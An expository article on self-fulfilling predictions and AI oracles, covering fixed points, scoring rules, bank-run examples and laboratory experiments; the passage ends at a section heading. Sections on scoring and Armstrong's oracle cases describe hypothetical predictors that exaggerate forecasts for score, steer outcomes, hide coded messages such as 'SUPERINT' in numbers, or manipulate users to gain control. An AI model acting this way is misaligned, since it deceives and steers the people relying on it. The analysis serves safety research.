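# How a predictor's choice among several self-fulfilling predictions can steer events

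## Self-fulfilling predictions and why one question can have several

A self-fulfilling prediction is a forecast that proves correct after people have heard it and reacted to it. A forecast of a comet's return doesn't affect the comet, but people may act on a forecast about themselves. For example, a published chance of recession may change what firms invest, and a poll may change who turns out to vote. A forecaster who wants to be right therefore needs a number that will still be right after publication. There may be one such number or several. If there are several, the forecaster will be accurate with any of them, but each brings about a different outcome.

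Economists and sociologists have argued about self-fulfilling predictions for about a century, and AI safety researchers have recently joined them. One proposal for making advanced AI less dangerous is to build it as a *predictor*, or oracle, which answers questions about the world and takes no other action. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, points out that people consult an oracle because they want its answers to affect what they do, so its influence on events is not a defect. Heitzig worries about questions with several answers that would each be correct once announced, because whatever chooses among them influences what happens.

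### The reaction function

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain company will survive the year. The predictor announces a probability p, between 0 and 1. People read it and respond, and the event then has some true probability, which may differ from p. Write f(p) for that true probability. The *reaction function* f gives, for every possible announcement, the probability that would follow from it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, take f(p) to be the predictor's own belief about the event once it has announced p, which for a very well-informed predictor comes to the same thing. An announcement is self-fulfilling when

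f(p) = p,

and mathematicians call such a p a *fixed point* of f. The *baseline* is the probability of the event if no prediction is announced.

The fixed points of f can be seen on a graph with the announced probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting true probability on the vertical axis. They are the points where the curve of f meets the diagonal, the line on which the two probabilities are equal. The event is more likely than forecast where the curve is above the diagonal, and less likely where it is below.

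A prediction about a comet doesn't affect the comet, so the curve is flat and meets the diagonal once, at the baseline. A prediction about people can affect what they do, so the curve may slope up or down. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. A platform that expects a visitor to like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely, while a forecast of light traffic on a road attracts drivers and fills it.

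Suppose the true probability of an event rises with the announced forecast p, according to f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. Announcing 0.6 makes the true probability 0.5, so that forecast is wrong. Announcing 0.4 makes the true probability 0.4, so that forecast is correct.

### The early debate

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economists could not forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone. He argued that a forecast published with authority and reach would itself affect economic activity, and so change the outcome it predicted. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, describe the regress behind this pessimism. The forecaster works out how people will react and corrects the forecast, but people then react to the corrected forecast, which makes it wrong too, and so on without end.

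Twenty years after Morgenstern, the sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is flourishing until a rumour that it is insolvent leads depositors to queue to withdraw their money. The queue frightens other depositors into joining it, and the bank fails. Merton also names the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true.

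In Merton's definition the prophecy is false at the start and becomes true through what people do about it. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, finds this hard to apply. If the police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it may make no sense to ask whether the crowd was "really" peaceable beforehand. Biggs asks instead whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and speaks of beliefs that are "false or arbitrary". Arbitrary is the better word for forecasts that satisfy f(p) = p. Had all the depositors thought the bank sound, it would have stayed sound, and they would have been just as right as the depositors who panicked. (Biggs also requires that some of the people involved misunderstand what caused the outcome. The condition f(p) = p does not, and every reader may know perfectly well that the forecast moved them.)

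In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts that might draw voters to the leader or to the underdog, answered Morgenstern. They proved that a correct public forecast exists if the quantity being forecast has an upper and a lower limit and if reactions are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. In the drawing, the curve starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0. It ends on the right edge, on or below the diagonal, because no probability is above 1. A continuous curve between those two ends must touch the diagonal, where the forecast is correct.

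Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to questions with more than two possible outcomes. Any continuous rule that moves each point of a solid disc or triangle to a point in the same figure must leave at least one point in place.

The proof holds even if a forecaster could not reach the right number by correcting mistakes. Grunberg and Modigliani made this point in a 1965 note replying to the philosopher Roger Buck, who had read them as needing the successive corrections to converge. Suppose that when a forecaster announces probability p of a jam on a bypass, the true probability becomes f(p) = 1 − 1.5p, or 0 once p passes two thirds, because warnings send drivers elsewhere. A forecast of 0.4 is correct, since f(0.4) = 0.4. But a forecaster who starts at 0.5 and then announces each resulting probability in turn never reaches it. Announcing 0.5 makes the true probability 0.25, announcing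 0.25 makes it 0.625, and announcing 0.625 makes it about 0.06. After two more rounds, the forecasts keep alternating between 0 and 1.

Later critics mostly attacked the assumption of continuity. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) reviews their cases. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can take only eleven values. Voters treat 42.9% and 43% alike. Shoppers who would pay $39.99 balk at $40. The first case is not a problem for forecasts of a probability, since a candidate's chance of winning can take any value even though the vote count cannot. The other two are a problem because readers who respond to thresholds create jumps in f, and the curve can jump across the diagonal without touching it.

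Only a downward jump can leave a question without a correct forecast, however. If a higher forecast never lowers the probability of the event, the curve can jump only upwards, so it cannot get from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it. Jumps may therefore have this effect where readers push against the forecast, but not where they follow it, as they do when a question has several correct forecasts.

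Two later results clarify how far the 1954 theorem extends. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, uses a model of exchange under uncertainty and finds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets a more positive result by letting the predictor randomise. Suppose an event is certain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and impossible otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51, the event happens half the time, and a test too coarse to distinguish those two forecasts will find no error.

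Perdomo proves that a learner can find such forecasts efficiently from data alone, without knowing how people react to them and even if they react abruptly. But the accuracy may have little value, because Perdomo also constructs a case in which a forecast passes every test and explains none of the variation in outcomes. For example, a forecast of 50% for everybody would do this if publishing it turned each case into a coin toss.

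### Why there may be more than one

The 1954 theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but does not limit how many there can be. Heitzig writes that the trouble with self-consistent forecasts is "not existence but multiplicity". Whether a question can have several fixed points depends on the slope of f, which is how many points the true probability rises for each one-point rise in the forecast.

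If the slope stays below 1, the curve always climbs more slowly than the diagonal or falls, so it stays below the diagonal after meeting it and there is only one fixed point. Banach's fixed-point theorem is the general version. It guarantees exactly one fixed point if any change in the announcement changes the outcome by at most some fixed fraction, less than 1, of that change. For yes-or-no questions this condition is stricter than necessary, since it also rules out steep falls. The bypass curve falls by 1.5 points for every point the forecast rises and still meets the diagonal only once.

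Now suppose that 0.2 and 0.7 would both be correct if announced. Then a 50-point rise in the forecast, from 0.2 to 0.7, raises the true probability by 50 points too. Between two fixed points, in other words, f rises one-for-one on average. If it is flatter than that on some stretch, it has to be steeper on another to make up the difference. The one way round this is a curve that runs exactly along the diagonal from 0.2 to 0.7, so that the event has whatever probability in that range the predictor cares to name. Leaving that limiting case aside, somewhere between any two correct answers a one-point rise in the forecast must raise the true probability by more than one point. (The converse fails: a steep stretch may lie wholly on one side of the diagonal.)

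Such a strong reaction most likely comes from people watching one another. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, divides a population into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a road are hermits. Depositors at a bank are trackers. An alarming forecast gives each depositor a reason to withdraw money and to expect that others will too, and each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw. Oesterheld and colleagues give a reaction function for a newspaper's forecast of a bank run under which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct once printed.

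### Attracting and repelling fixed points

Some self-fulfilling predictions withstand small errors better than others. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Announcing either 0.1 or 0.9 would make that the true probability. Announcing 0.8 would too, but that prediction is less stable under small errors.

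To see what "precariously" means, suppose that the slope of f is 1.5 at 0.8 and 0.5 at 0.9. If the oracle announces 0.79, one point too low, the true probability is about 0.785. If it then announces 0.785, the true probability falls to about 0.778. The gap from 0.8 grows by half in every round, and the forecasts move towards 0.1. Near 0.9 the error shrinks instead, so announcing 0.89 leads to about 0.895, then to about 0.897, and the forecasts approach 0.9.

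Each round of re-forecasting multiplies a small error by the slope at the fixed point. A fixed point is *attracting* if the size of that slope is below 1 and *repelling* if it is above 1. A negative slope only makes the forecasts alternate from one side of the fixed point to the other. On the bypass, the slope at 0.4 is −1.5, so 0.4 is repelling. If good forecasts always help the founder, corrections that begin above 0.8 end at 0.9, and those that begin below it end at 0.1.

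This arrangement is typical. A continuous curve that starts above the diagonal, ends below it and crosses cleanly each time must cross an odd number of times, alternately downwards and upwards, and every upward crossing is repelling. A question with more than one accurate answer will therefore normally have at least three, and at least one of them will be unstable. An unstable answer is still accurate, so an oracle that announced exactly 0.8 would be right. But a predictor that reaches its answers by repeated correction, as when engineers keep retraining it on the results of its own forecasts, will almost never settle on an unstable answer.

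### Paying for accuracy

People who want accurate forecasts commonly use a scoring rule, a formula that scores a forecast against the actual outcome. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if forecasters get the highest score, on average, only by reporting their true belief, provided that the report does not affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues use the quadratic score, among others. If a forecaster gives a yes-or-no event probability p, the quadratic score is 1 − 2(1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − 2p² if it does not.

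Say a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 earns 0.82 if it rains and 0.02 if it stays dry, for an average of 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. Reporting 0.9 earns 0.98 or −0.62, which averages 0.50. Reporting 0.5 earns 0.50 either way. If q is the true probability, the average score for a report p is

1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)².

As long as q stays put, only the last term depends on the report, and that term costs nothing only when p equals q.

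The proviso fails once the report affects the event, because q is then f(p) and both terms depend on p. The quantity 1 − 2q(1 − q) is greatest when q is near 0 or 1, so a forecaster scores higher with a confident accurate answer than with a hesitant accurate one. A false answer may score even higher. In the earlier example, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the only fixed point is 0.4, and the honest report of 0.4 scores 0.52 on average. Announcing 0 lowers the true probability to 0.2, so the forecaster scores 1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. The average is 0.60, the highest possible.

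The *score-maximising prediction*, called "performatively optimal" in the literature, is the announcement with the highest expected score, counting its own effect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are reaction functions that have a single fixed point but give some other report a higher expected score.

### Steering power

*Steering power* is how far the outcome moves when the predictor switches from one accurate answer to another. For Heitzig's founder it is 80 percentage points, the gap between 0.1 and 0.9. Choosing between those two answers by coin toss would move her prospects as far as choosing deliberately, because the gap depends on her investors and staff, not on the predictor.

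A predictor can influence an event without having any power to steer it. Suppose f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and the baseline is 0.3. Publishing the accurate forecast, 0.4, raises the chance of the event by ten percentage points, which may matter a good deal to the people affected. But 0.4 is the only accurate forecast, so a predictor that must be accurate has no choice, and its steering power is zero. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "steering" more broadly, for any reduction in prediction error that a system gets by changing the world it predicts instead of learning about it. That would include the false report of 0 in the scoring example.

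The false report is also a lie, and it can be detected from the outcomes. If a predictor keeps announcing 0 for events that happen one time in five, anyone who keeps a tally will notice. A tally can't reveal a switch between self-fulfilling predictions, because each of them is accurate. Perdomo remarks that when outcomes behave as though drawn from the forecasts themselves, an observer may conclude that the predictor has no influence on them and is simply very good. Suppose a hundred founders in the same position consult the predictor, and it tells each of them that the chance of success is 0.1. About ninety fail, and the predictor's record is excellent. If it had told each of them 0.9, about ten would have failed, and its record would have been just as good.

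## A bank-run forecast with three accurate answers

A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers look at the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Oesterheld and colleagues suppose that after the paper prints a probability p, the true probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The terms after the first p give the gap between the forecast and the true chance of a run. The gap is zero only when one of the brackets is zero, so only forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are accurate. Forecasts between 0.1 and 0.6 are too high. For example, a printed 0.3 leads to a true chance of 0.246. Forecasts between 0.6 and 0.9 are too low, and a printed 0.75 leads to a true chance of 0.772.

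The slope of f is 0.40 at 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9, so 0.1 and 0.9 are attracting and 0.6 is repelling. A paper that kept correcting its forecast would end at 0.1 if it started below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it started above. Readers respond more than one-for-one to changes in the forecast when it is between 0.3 and about 0.77.

An editor who cares only about accuracy can print 0.1 or 0.9, and the choice moves the chance of a run by 80 percentage points, even though the bank's loans, cash and depositors are the same in both cases. The editor also can't tell which forecast describes what would have happened anyway, because the function doesn't give the chance of a run when the paper prints no forecast. Its value of 0.081 is the chance after the paper prints a forecast of zero.

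### What a score-maximising forecaster prints

Suppose the newspaper rewards its forecaster with the quadratic score. Among the three honest forecasts, 0.6 earns 0.52 on average, while 0.1 and 0.9 each earn 0.82. The score therefore rules out 0.6 but leaves a tie between the two forecasts that matter to depositors. They tie only because 0.1 happens to be as far from 0 as 0.9 is from 1. If the upper forecast had been 0.92, it would have earned 0.853, and an honest forecaster maximizing the score would have chosen that forecast, which makes a run likely.

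Heitzig says a scored predictor can lower its loss by choosing among self-fulfilling answers. But on this function, a forecaster that accounts for its own effect on the outcome scores better with an answer that is not self-fulfilling. The table gives expected scores under the quadratic and logarithmic rules. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. These scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

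| Printed forecast | True chance of a run | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 | minus infinity |
| 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.844 | −0.314 |
| 0.055 | 0.086 | 0.841 | −0.301 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.520 | −0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 0.973 | 0.937 | 0.880 | −0.252 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 | minus infinity |

Under the quadratic rule, the best forecast is 1. The true chance of a run is then 0.946, so the forecaster earns 1 with probability 0.946 and −1 with probability 0.054, an average of 0.892. Under the logarithmic rule, the best forecast is about 0.973, because a forecast of 1 risks an unlimited penalty if the bank survives. Under both rules, the forecaster does best with a forecast that makes a run likely but overstates its probability.

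The exaggeration is small, however. A reader who checked many such forecasts would find that banks given a 97% chance of a run had one about 94% of the time, and would probably think the newspaper was fairly good at predicting runs.

The forecaster is indifferent to whether the bank fails. It chooses the run because a forecast of certain collapse has a 5.4% chance of being wrong, compared with 8.1% for a forecast of certain safety. That difference comes from the position of the middle fixed point, 0.6, which a score-maximiser would never forecast. If that point were at 0.4, the curve would be the mirror image of the present one, and the forecaster would forecast 0 and probably leave the bank standing. At exactly 0.5, the two forecasts would tie.

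### Why the best-paid forecast is almost never honest

If the forecaster raises the forecast from the honest 0.9 to 0.91, the true chance of a run rises to about 0.906, so the forecast is now wrong by 0.4 percentage points. Under the quadratic rule, that error lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.00003. But a run is now a little more certain, and the extra predictability raises the expected score by 0.010, about 300 times as much.

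The same result holds for nearly any reaction function f, because a small error lowers the score in proportion to the error's square, while the gain in predictability raises it in proportion to the error itself. Some small step away from an honest forecast therefore raises the expected score, except at two kinds of fixed point. At the first, the slope of f is zero, so a small change in the forecast has no effect on the event. At the second, a small change in the true probability makes no difference to an honest forecaster's score. Under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, this happens only at a probability of 0.5.

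Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a smooth reaction function drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out family, the probability is zero that the score-maximising prediction is both a fixed point and strictly between 0 and 1. Having both properties would take a coincidence, like a randomly drawn curve passing through a particular point at a particular angle.

The restriction to forecasts strictly between 0 and 1 matters. If publishing a forecast of 1 would make the run certain, then 1 is a fixed point with the highest possible quadratic score, and a score-maximiser publishes it. That forecaster is honest but has caused the run, so removing the incentive to exaggerate would not help the depositors.

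On yes-or-no questions, the error from exaggerating is at most half the steepest slope of f under the quadratic rule and about 0.22 times that slope under the logarithmic rule. If a ten-point rise in a forecast never moves the event's probability by more than two points, the error can't exceed 10 points under the first rule or about 4.5 under the second. The newspaper's errors are well below these limits. Its readers' steepest response has a slope of 1.245, which would allow errors of 62 and 28 points, but the actual errors are 5.4 and 3.6. Oesterheld and colleagues also design rules that make the error on yes-or-no questions as small as one likes, but under those rules the forecaster still prefers one fixed point over the others.

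They ran simulations to see how often the errors are serious. For yes-or-no questions, they used straight-line reaction functions with slopes between 0 and 1. The worst errors reached the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. At steeper slopes the worst errors shrank, partly because a forecast must stay between 0 and 1 and partly because a steeper line lies closer to the diagonal, where every forecast is nearly right.

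For questions with five possible outcomes, they drew 1,000 linear reaction functions at random and dropped the 52 for which the search took more than two minutes. They measured each error as the straight-line distance between the five announced probabilities and the five true ones. The average error was 0.10, roughly the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another, and half of the errors fell between 0.04 and 0.14. Errors tended to be larger when forecasts had more influence (a correlation of 0.31) and when the fixed point was farther from an even split among the outcomes (0.41).

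These simulations measure only exaggeration. Except in degenerate cases, a linear function of this kind has a single fixed point, so the simulations can't show how a forecaster chooses among several. Nobody knows how closely random linear functions resemble the reactions of real readers.

### A small lie with a large effect

So far the score-maximiser has given forecasts close to a fixed point, but it doesn't have to, even when there is only one. Oesterheld and colleagues construct reaction functions that stay close to the diagonal over most of their range. In one of them, the true probability is 0.8 for any forecast of 0.8 or more, and below that it falls by 0.97 points for each point the forecast falls. The only accurate forecast is 0.8, which earns a quadratic score of 0.68. But a forecast of 0 makes the true probability 0.024 and earns 0.952.

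The forecaster publishes a forecast of 0 and is wrong by 2.4 points. The event is now very unlikely, whereas the accurate forecast would have made it very likely. Steering power is zero in this example, but a forecaster that tolerates small inaccuracies still has 78 points of influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues mention the precaution of consulting a predictor only on questions with a single, desirable fixed point. This works if the predictor reports fixed points but, as the example illustrates, fails if it maximises its score. As the slope approaches 1, the highest-scoring forecast can lie further and further from the accurate one, up to the full length of the scale.

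Machine-learning researchers have found the same split between whole models. They call a model performatively stable, the counterpart of a fixed point, if no other model would better fit the data that appear once people have started using it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, explains that there may be several stable models and that the best-scoring model need not be one of them, but that under certain assumptions a stable model is a good approximation to the best one. Without those assumptions, the approximation can be poor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), by Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any model available, and the gap between its loss and the best model's has no upper limit.

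### Which accurate answer earns most

Even if the forecaster is confined to accurate answers, its score still favors some over others. An appendix by Oesterheld and colleagues proves that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point that is a weighted average of other fixed points never gets the highest average score. In the bank example, 0.6 is three eighths of 0.1 plus five eighths of 0.9. Under such a rule, an honest forecaster's average score, plotted against the true probability, is a curve that lies below the straight line joining any two of its points, everywhere between them. The score at 0.6 is therefore lower than the same weighted average of the scores at 0.1 and 0.9, so at least one of those two answers scores higher.

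So on a yes-or-no question, the accurate answer with the best score is always either the lowest or the highest. With more than two outcomes, it is always a corner of the shape that the fixed points span. A forecaster that maximises its score will therefore never choose an accurate answer in between.

Whether 0.1 or 0.9 scores higher depends on the scoring rule. The quadratic and logarithmic rules treat a run and its absence alike, so they give higher expected scores to accurate answers nearer to certainty, and 0.1 and 0.9 tie. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 to the quadratic rule whenever a run occurs, the new rule is still strictly proper, because when the forecast doesn't influence the event, the forecaster's report doesn't affect the bonus. When the forecast does influence the event, the bonus breaks the tie, and 0.9 scores 0.91 on average while 0.1 scores 0.83. A bonus for no run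 would reverse the order. Strict propriety is the standard guarantee of honest forecasts, but it doesn't limit which of several honest forecasts the designer can make score highest.

Adding no bonus isn't neutral either, because the ordinary rules give higher scores when outcomes are easy to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives this as a main reason to worry about oracles, since an oracle evaluated on accuracy scores higher by using its answers to make the world more predictable. A predictable outcome may be good or bad for the people it affects, but the score doesn't take into account the depositors' savings or anyone else's interests.

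Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, find the same incentive when a forecaster predicts the outcome of each option before people choose one. In their example, traffic jams are harder to predict on one highway, Route A, than on Route B. A forecaster can falsely predict a terrible jam on Route A, so that every driver takes Route B, and forecast Route B correctly. The false forecast is never discovered because nobody takes Route A.

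A numerical version, which they adapt from Othman and Sandholm, shows how the lie can hurt the decision-maker. One option succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time, and the decision-maker always takes the option with the higher forecast. The forecaster's score is minus the squared error, so zero is perfect. If the forecaster truthfully reports 0.5 and 0.25, the decision-maker takes the first option and the forecaster averages −0.25. If it reports 0.2 and 0.25, the decision-maker takes the second option and the forecaster averages about −0.19. The lie improves the forecaster's score and halves the decision-maker's chance of success, even though the forecast for the chosen option is exactly right.

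In this setting, the forecast influences the choice but not what follows from it. Although this should make honesty easier to reward, Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can still favor inaccurate forecasts. Their result applies to any ordinary rule that can give a higher score to a slightly wrong forecast of an easy question than to a perfect forecast of a hard one. If nothing restricts how the choice depends on the forecast, there are cases in which the highest-scoring forecast is wrong even about the option people end up taking.

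### The perverse donor

In the bank example, the possible harm is limited to one bank. But Stuart Armstrong argued in 2019 that an accurate public prediction can lead to an arbitrarily bad outcome, unrelated to what would have happened without the prediction.

In Armstrong's example, a rich donor is willing to give up to £2,000,000 and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the recipient to predict the amount, then tears up the cheque and writes another for one pound less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0. If the donor instead adds a pound to the prediction, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The same holds if the donor changes the prediction by only a penny or starts with a different cheque. If the range of possible amounts is wider, for example because the donor is also a regulator who can impose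 fines, the accurate prediction is more extreme.

*Nash equilibriums can be arbitrarily bad* describes a game with the same structure. Two players each name an amount up to £1,000,000. Both receive the lower of the two amounts, and whoever named the higher one pays the other two pence. If both name the full million, either can gain a penny by naming one penny less. The same is true at every lower amount above zero, so the only pair of amounts that neither player would want to change alone is zero and zero. In both examples, a tiny incentive applies at every step, so the result moves all the way to the end of the range.

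Accepting less precise predictions doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong considers accepting any prediction within a pound of the truth. Every amount from nothing to two million then passes, and the average is the original million, but only because of how the example is set up. With a slightly different quirk or another original cheque, the average would no longer match the original amount.

Tolerance causes the same problem in the bank example. If the newspaper accepts any forecast that turns out to be within one percentage point of the outcome, 18 of the 101 whole-percentage forecasts qualify: 9 to 11, 56 to 64 and 87 to 92. The tolerance adds answers without bringing any of them closer to a baseline, and half of the 18 are around 60, the least stable of the three fixed points.

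### What the argument assumes

The donor example depends mainly on two assumptions, one of which is about how the donor responds to the prediction. The donor follows the prediction pound for pound across a range of two million, so the reaction function has a slope of exactly 1. Suppose the donor instead moved only a fraction s of the way from the original cheque towards the prediction, and then subtracted the pound. The accurate prediction would be 1/(1 − s) pounds below the original cheque, which is £10 if s = 0.9 and £100 if s = 0.99. For the one-pound deduction to lose the recipient the whole million, s would have to be 0.999999.

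Armstrong concedes most of this. Real donations usually result from a longer process involving several people, and a prediction would hardly change them. When predictions do fulfil themselves, as they sometimes do in politics, the situation was usually one that could already have gone several ways. Bank runs are an example. A slope near or above 1 is absurd for a donor, but not for depositors who watch one another.

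The other assumption is about what a prediction may contain. A sum of money can vary widely, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. But a probability alone is enough to break the link between an accurate forecast and the baseline. Perdomo constructs a case, much like the donor example, in which a forecast of a probability passes every test and explains nothing. The true chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 0.5, and one point below it for higher ones, so only forecasts randomized closely around 0.5 pass, whatever the baseline was. Forecasts of 0 or 1 would each be wrong by only one point and would make the outcome almost certain. When the prediction is only a probability, the harm is limited to the event or its absence, along with whatever readers do in response.

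Armstrong's more alarming cases have no such limit, because the answer gives readers new ideas. The owner of a million-dollar company that makes a hundred thousand dollars a year asks an AI system for next year's profit. If it answers zero, the owner concludes that it has foreseen some disaster and gives up, and the company folds. If it answers ten million, the owner searches the company's projects for anything that could earn that much, finds one wild gamble, and puts everything into it. The forecast is accurate if the gamble pays off.

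In the most exotic case, the system predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits spell "SUPERINT" when split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and read as positions in the alphabet. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then produces the predicted profit. Armstrong adds that the system need not intend any of this, since it may only have found a prediction that would come true once announced.

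The worry predates the bank-run example. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, expected most oracles to have a motive to gain control over the world by using their answers to manipulate users. One reply is that a system that has only ever made ordinary forecasts is unlikely to come up with a coded message that manipulates people. Armstrong agrees that this is a practical barrier for many designs but fears that a system could get past it gradually. Ordinary forecasts already change behaviour a little, so a system that learns to give the most self-confirming ones is learning how people respond. More exotic manipulation, such as a coded message, would extend what it already does.

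The three company forecasts differ greatly in how much room they have for a coded message. A profit figure in pence, no larger than the one in the example, has some nineteen trillion possible values, more than enough to encode eight letters. A whole-number percentage has only 101, too few for even two letters. A probability given to twelve decimal places could also encode all eight letters, as could a long enough series of rounded probabilities. Rounding therefore restricts coded messages only if someone also limits the number of questions.

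Rounding doesn't stop the forecast of zero profit from fulfilling itself, since an owner who reads that the company has a 2% chance of surviving the year may still close it. It only partly prevents the forecast of ten million. A system that can only give percentages can't come up with that figure itself, but somebody can put it in the question by asking how likely profits are to exceed ten million. An answer of 90% might then send the owner off to look for the gamble. The idea would have come from whoever wrote the question, but the predictor's choice of answer would still have determined whether the owner acted on it.

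A rule that the newspaper's system may print only a whole-number percentage about this bank would prevent the coded messages and wild gambles, but it would still allow all three accurate forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent.

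## Laboratory games, markets and medical models where a forecast shaped the outcome

In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a newspaper's accurate forecast can save or ruin a bank only because they assume that depositors react very strongly to it. Many studies show that forecasts change what people do, but few measure whether the effect is large enough for a question to have several accurate answers. That requires the outcome to shift by at least as much as the forecast over some part of the scale. The best evidence of such a strong reaction comes from laboratory bank runs, and even there it appears only under rather narrow conditions.

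### Bank runs that followed a random message

Arifovic and Jiang (2014), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, had people play bank depositors in groups of ten. In each round, every player had one unit of money in the bank and chose to withdraw it or wait. If all ten waited, each received 2 units, and if all ten withdrew, each received 1. A lone withdrawer got something in between, and each withdrawal left less money for the players who waited. Everyone waiting and everyone withdrawing are both equilibria, meaning that no player can gain by being the only one to switch.

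Before each round, all the players saw the same message, which forecast either many withdrawals or few. A computer generated the messages at random. The experimenters told the players this, and said they knew no better than the players how many people would withdraw. Economists call such a signal a sunspot because it has no bearing on the bank's condition and can matter only if people expect one another to react to it. The players first played six practice rounds, in which the experimenters set the number of withdrawals to match the messages, and then 50 rounds for money.

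Arifovic and Jiang ran three versions, with six groups in each. The versions differed in how many of the ten players had to wait for waiting to pay as much as withdrawing. When two were enough, hardly anyone withdrew, with an average of 0.21 withdrawals after a forecast of few and 0.26 after a forecast of many. When nine had to wait, most players withdrew whatever the forecast, with averages of 8.09 and 8.78.

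When seven had to wait, four of the six groups followed the messages for all 50 rounds. These groups averaged between 0.4 and 2.1 withdrawals after a forecast of few, and between 7.8 and 8.5 after a forecast of many. The bank ran out of money in 71% to 86% of the rounds with a forecast of many withdrawals and in none of the rounds with a forecast of few. Its assets and terms were the same throughout, so in these four groups two opposite forecasts were both self-fulfilling.

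The other two groups followed the messages for 26 and 20 rounds and then withdrew regardless of the message. In some of their earlier rounds, forecasts of few withdrawals had not come true because withdrawals had not fallen far enough. Arifovic and Jiang infer that players need to see a message come true strongly and repeatedly before they rely on it.

In theory both outcomes are equilibria in all three versions, so you can't tell from the payoffs alone whether a forecaster has a choice. The messages affected behavior only where players couldn't guess what the others would do. In the version where two were enough, a forecast of mass withdrawal was wrong because the players were too sure of one another to act on it. Arifovic and Jiang had expected this. In an earlier experiment without messages, Arifovic, Jiang and Xu had found that groups behaved predictably when the required number was low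 or high, and unpredictably when it was six or seven.

In *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna designed a laboratory economy with three steady states and got similar results. Some groups moved between the high and low states according to meaningless announcements, and others seemed to settle in one of the two. This matches the bank example, where forecasts settle at 0.1 or 0.9 and never at 0.6.

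### Larger groups ignored the messages

Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020), in *Ten Isn’t Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, repeated the bank-run game with 1,246 people by linking laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia. People played in groups of ten or of 78 to 90. None of the twelve large groups ended up following the messages. Eight played with the payoffs of the seven-in-ten version, and all eight ended in a run. The other four played a safer version, in which waiting paid as well as withdrawing if half the group waited, and all four ended up waiting. One large group followed the messages for most of the game, but when the forecast changed back to few withdrawals in round 39, too few players returned to waiting, and the group settled on withdrawing.

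Of the twelve small groups with the riskier payoffs, five settled on withdrawing, five on waiting and two on following the messages. Six of the twelve had the same payoffs as the successful 2014 version and messages that changed equally rarely. None of those six ended up following the messages, compared with four of six in 2014. With so few groups, chance or a change in procedure could explain the difference. It is safer to conclude that a random message can determine the outcome in a small group than that it usually will.

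Withdrawal rates in the large and small groups did not differ significantly in the first round for money, but they diverged as players saw the results. Questionnaire answers suggested that players in large groups were less certain of what the others would do. Uncertainty allowed the messages to influence players in groups of ten, but in large groups it seems to have made players choose the safe option. Only the pessimistic forecast would therefore have been accurate for large groups with risky payoffs.

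These experiments can't show how a large group would respond to a forecast from a source it had learned to trust, because the players knew that the messages were worthless. So although real banks have far more than 90 depositors, the results don't establish that a forecaster could never talk those depositors out of a run. Events outside the laboratory don't settle the matter either. Arifovic and Jiang mention a letter that US Senator Charles Schumer released in June 2008, questioning whether the bank IndyMac was viable. Some people blamed the letter for the panic among IndyMac's depositors, but there is no way to test whether the bank would have survived without it.

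### False popularity in a music market

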